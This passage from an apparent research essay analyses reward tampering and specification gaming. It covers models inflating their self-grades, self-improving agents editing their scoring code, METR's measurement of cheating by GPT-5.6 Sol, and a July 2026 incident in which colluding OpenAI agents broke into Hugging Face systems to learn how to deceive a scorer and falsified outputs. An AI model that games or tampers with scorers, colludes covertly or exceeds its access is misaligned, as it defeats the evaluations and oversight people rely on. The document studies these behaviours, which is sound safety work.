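- **Control:** an external score set the reward, and the model gave no grade.
- **Honest:** the model graded its own answer, but the external score still set the reward.
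- **Selfgrade:** the model's own grade was its reward.

The last two arrangements used the same prompts, so any difference between them must come from linking the grade to the reward. When Llama set its own reward for summaries, the reward rose to about 0.95 while its accuracy stayed near 0.05, compared with about 0.20 in the control runs.

The paper measures grade inflation as the average grade minus the average accuracy. For summaries, inflation was about 0.92 when the grade set the reward and about 0.55 when it didn't, so the link to reward accounts for roughly 0.37. The models appeared to overrate their summaries even without an incentive, but the paper scored the summaries with ROUGE, which measures overlap with a reference summary and can give a low score to a good summary that uses different words. For film reviews, where the right answer is clear, inflation was about 0.20 with the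 link and close to zero or negative without it.

Mistral still got 75 percent of its arithmetic right while inflating its grades. The paper suggests that more capable models may treat honest work and tampering as two sources of reward. A simpler explanation is that training did little to remove a skill the model already had, since the reward in these runs didn't depend directly on the answer.

Inflating a grade is a basic form of reward-input tampering, since the reward function relies on the grade as a report about the answer and the model falsifies that report. But the researchers had given the model direct control of its reward by linking it to the grades. The model didn't have to discover the link or plan around it, because high grades brought high rewards and training made them more common. The paper cautions that a more capable model might inflate its grades even without the link, for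 instance to influence whether its developers deploy it.

### When the score decides which code survives

A self-improving agent rewrites its own harness, the program that runs the language model, gives it tools, scores its results and keeps its records. The system tests each new version on a set of tasks and keeps the versions that score well. The score doesn't retrain the language model, but it selects code much as reward selects behavior.

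In *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents*, Wang, Zhang and Shao (2026) searched for changes that make a version of an agent look better without making it more capable, or that break rules such as those on access and record-keeping. In one example, most of the edits were harmless, but two lines replaced the measured accuracy with 1.0 before the program saved it.

Nobody had labelled the real changes as tampering or harmless, so the researchers first tested possible auditors on edits they had planted. They paired each piece of tampering with a harmless edit that was in the same place and had the same apparent purpose. They chose GPT-5.6 Luna, a relatively cheap OpenAI model, which located 74.9 percent of the planted tampering and wrongly flagged 6.3 percent of the harmless edits. They then ran it on published records from five systems. Four of these rewrite their own harnesses,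 while ScientistOne, an automated research system, edits only its workspace and shared settings.

| System | Iterations with at least one finding | Findings per iteration | Average findings still present in the final best agent | Part of the process with many of the findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADAS | 84.6% | 1.12 | Unknown | Running the agent (42%) |
| HyperAgents | 73.6% | 0.94 | 5.2 | Evaluation (59%) |
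| DGM | 63.1% | 1.18 | 3.5 | Recording (30%) |
| ScientistOne | 29.6% | 0.31 | 1.0 | Running the agent (41%) |
| AFlow | 18.3% | 0.18 | 0.3 | Evaluation (38%) |

These rates depend on a single auditor, which can wrongly flag any of the many edits an iteration may contain. If an iteration had ten harmless edits, each with an independent 6.3 percent chance of being flagged, the auditor would flag at least one about 48 percent of the time. Ordinary edits probably cause fewer false alarms than the planted harmless ones, which closely resembled tampering. The auditor also missed a quarter of the planted tampering, so the true rates could be higher or lower than those in the table. The researchers checked a sample of its findings by hand.

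Only some of the findings in HyperAgents count as tampering with a score. About 250 of the 425 concerned evaluation code, which produces the score. A change to how an agent runs, by contrast, may only be a shortcut. The labels also don't depend on intent, so a careless bug that left failed runs out of an average would count the same as a deliberate attempt to hide them.

Selection can preserve such a bug even if no agent was trying to cheat. If a mistake raises the score, the system is more likely to keep the version that contains it and build later versions on it. In HyperAgents and DGM, some findings from the first ten iterations were still in the final agent after 80 to 100 iterations. The audit is therefore good evidence that self-improving systems need a scorer they can't edit, but weak evidence about what the underlying models are trying to do.

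### When the score is only a measurement

Evaluations show what models do when researchers haven't trained or prompted them to tamper. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) distinguishes reward hacking, which models learn from flawed rewards in training, from specification gaming, in which a deployed model exploits flaws in its instructions. It adds that reward hacking in training may often cause specification gaming later.

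Cheating can make an evaluation almost useless. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, tried to measure the 50 percent time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is the length of software task the model completes half the time. Task length is measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the evaluation environment or using strategies the task forbids. It detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same standard agent software.

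| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range |

The highest estimate is at least 23 times the lowest. The middle interval is so wide because leaving out the cheating attempts removed all the data for several of the long tasks that most affect the estimate. METR doesn't regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement. It judged from other benchmarks and the general trend that the model was not far beyond its rivals.

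The examples METR gives are closer to gaming than to tampering. In one task, the model used its intermediate submissions to learn about hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. In both cases it obtained information it wasn't supposed to have but left the scorer intact. Exploiting a bug in the evaluation environment would be tampering if the bug let the model alter the score or the data the scorer receives, and gaming otherwise.

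Misunderstood instructions don't fully explain why models cheat. METR (2025) monitored models' written reasoning during its evaluations and concluded that they know this kind of cheating goes against what users want, and do it anyway. The prompts and the exact wording of a task can also affect how often a model cheats, according to METR's later report on GPT-5.6 Sol. A cheating rate therefore applies only to a model in a particular set-up.

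### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were taking part in ExploitGym, an evaluation in which each agent must exploit a specified weakness in a program and retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves it succeeded. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

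OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says the main model involved was an internal research prototype that the company didn't intend to release. Greenblatt (2026) estimates in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for roughly 5 percent of the activity.

The agents that began looking for ways to cheat usually had ExploitGym tasks that were unintentionally impossible. Within hours, the agents could produce the correct flag for any task without completing it, but they expected the scorer to check how they had obtained it too. METR concludes that they carried out the attack mainly to find out how the scorer worked and how to deceive it, rather than to steal the answers. As METR understands it, OpenAI's version of the evaluation didn't include such a check, and the flags alone would have been enough.

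METR used AI systems to classify the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several motives. 97 showed an interest in the scorer or its code, and 89 wanted task solutions or records of earlier attempts. Around 60 percent mainly wanted to understand the scorer, and roughly 30 percent mainly wanted to find solutions or records. METR didn't have time to check these classifications carefully, and the AI systems that made them mostly ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that took part in the attack.

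The agents gained access to some of Hugging Face's private database records and repositories. They didn't find a general way to deceive the scorer by July 13, the end of the period METR investigated. Early on July 12, many of them stopped suddenly, probably before they could submit their answers, so METR doesn't know whether they would have succeeded. In at least 96 of about 1,300 agent records, agents had falsified outputs, although all the cases METR saw were small tests.

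Submitting a flag without doing the task would have been gaming, because the scorer would still have checked the flag as OpenAI had set it up to. Falsifying records to mislead the scorer is an attempt at input tampering. Some agents also tried to interfere with the grading process. All of this behavior targeted the scorer of an evaluation, not the reward used to train the models.

### What were the agents trying to achieve?

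One interpretation is that the agents were pursuing reward and treated the evaluation's scorer as its source. The attack fits this well, since the agents put so much effort into learning about the scorer. It fits less well that some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information about the scorer for the rest. Some of these agents had concluded that their own score was already lost, which left them little to risk but gave them no reason to help the others. Among the 100 agents in METR's sample, 21 gave helping other agents or strengthening the group as one of their reasons.

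*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) tests for reward-seeking more directly. A model that seeks the grader's approval usually behaves the same as one that tries to do the task, as it would with a perfect oracle. To separate the two, the researchers trained the model on invented documents to make it believe that the grader rewarded something users or developers didn't want. They then recorded whose preference the model followed.

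They applied this method to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. These versions often sided with the grader on coding and alignment tasks, and tended to do so more as training went on. The researchers also tested OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, whose behavior shifted towards the grader's supposed preferences by 33 percent on average, and by 86 percent after training that taught it to hack rewards.

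This is the best evidence here that reinforcement learning can make a model pursue what it thinks earns reward. But a model may try to satisfy a grader without tampering with it. The results also come from models that had no safety training or were deliberately trained to hack, so they don't show how strong the tendency is in models that companies release.

Another interpretation is that the models learned in training to make tests pass, and they keep doing it even when passing brings no reward. This fits Turner's argument that reward strengthens whatever behavior led to it. It also explains why a model would cheat in METR's evaluation, whose score had no effect on its training. But the July agents planned over several days and changed their methods when one failed, so they had learned something more flexible than a fixed habit. Passing the test had apparently become a goal they could plan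 for, much as a planning agent may adopt the goal of getting someone to press its reward button.

Evidence about their training would help settle this, but METR's investigation didn't cover how the behavior arose. Greenblatt notes that, according to OpenAI, agents had been using unauthorised message boards during training since May. If cooperating this way ever helped those agents earn reward, the July agents may have been repeating something that had worked before.

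The set-up also mattered. An agent with an impossible task can't score anything by honest work, so any chance of deceiving the scorer improves its expected score. Uuk and colleagues are similarly concerned that unusual training or leading prompts in reward hacking experiments may bring out behavior that would otherwise be rare.

An agent trying only to do the task as intended could have submitted nothing, so the task's impossibility doesn't fully explain the attack. In a sample of 10 to 30 records, METR found that agents often recognised they were doing something unintended. Ethical doubts rarely changed what they did. In the full set of records, METR found at most six cases in which an agent considered alerting a person, and none in which it tried to.

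The most plausible account combines these explanations. The impossible tasks gave the agents an occasion to cheat, and training had probably given them a strong drive to pass. It is unclear whether they aimed to pass for its own sake or to get reward. Researchers could test this by convincing an agent that a run's score will never be used in training. The agent should then stop cheating unless it aims to pass for its own sake.
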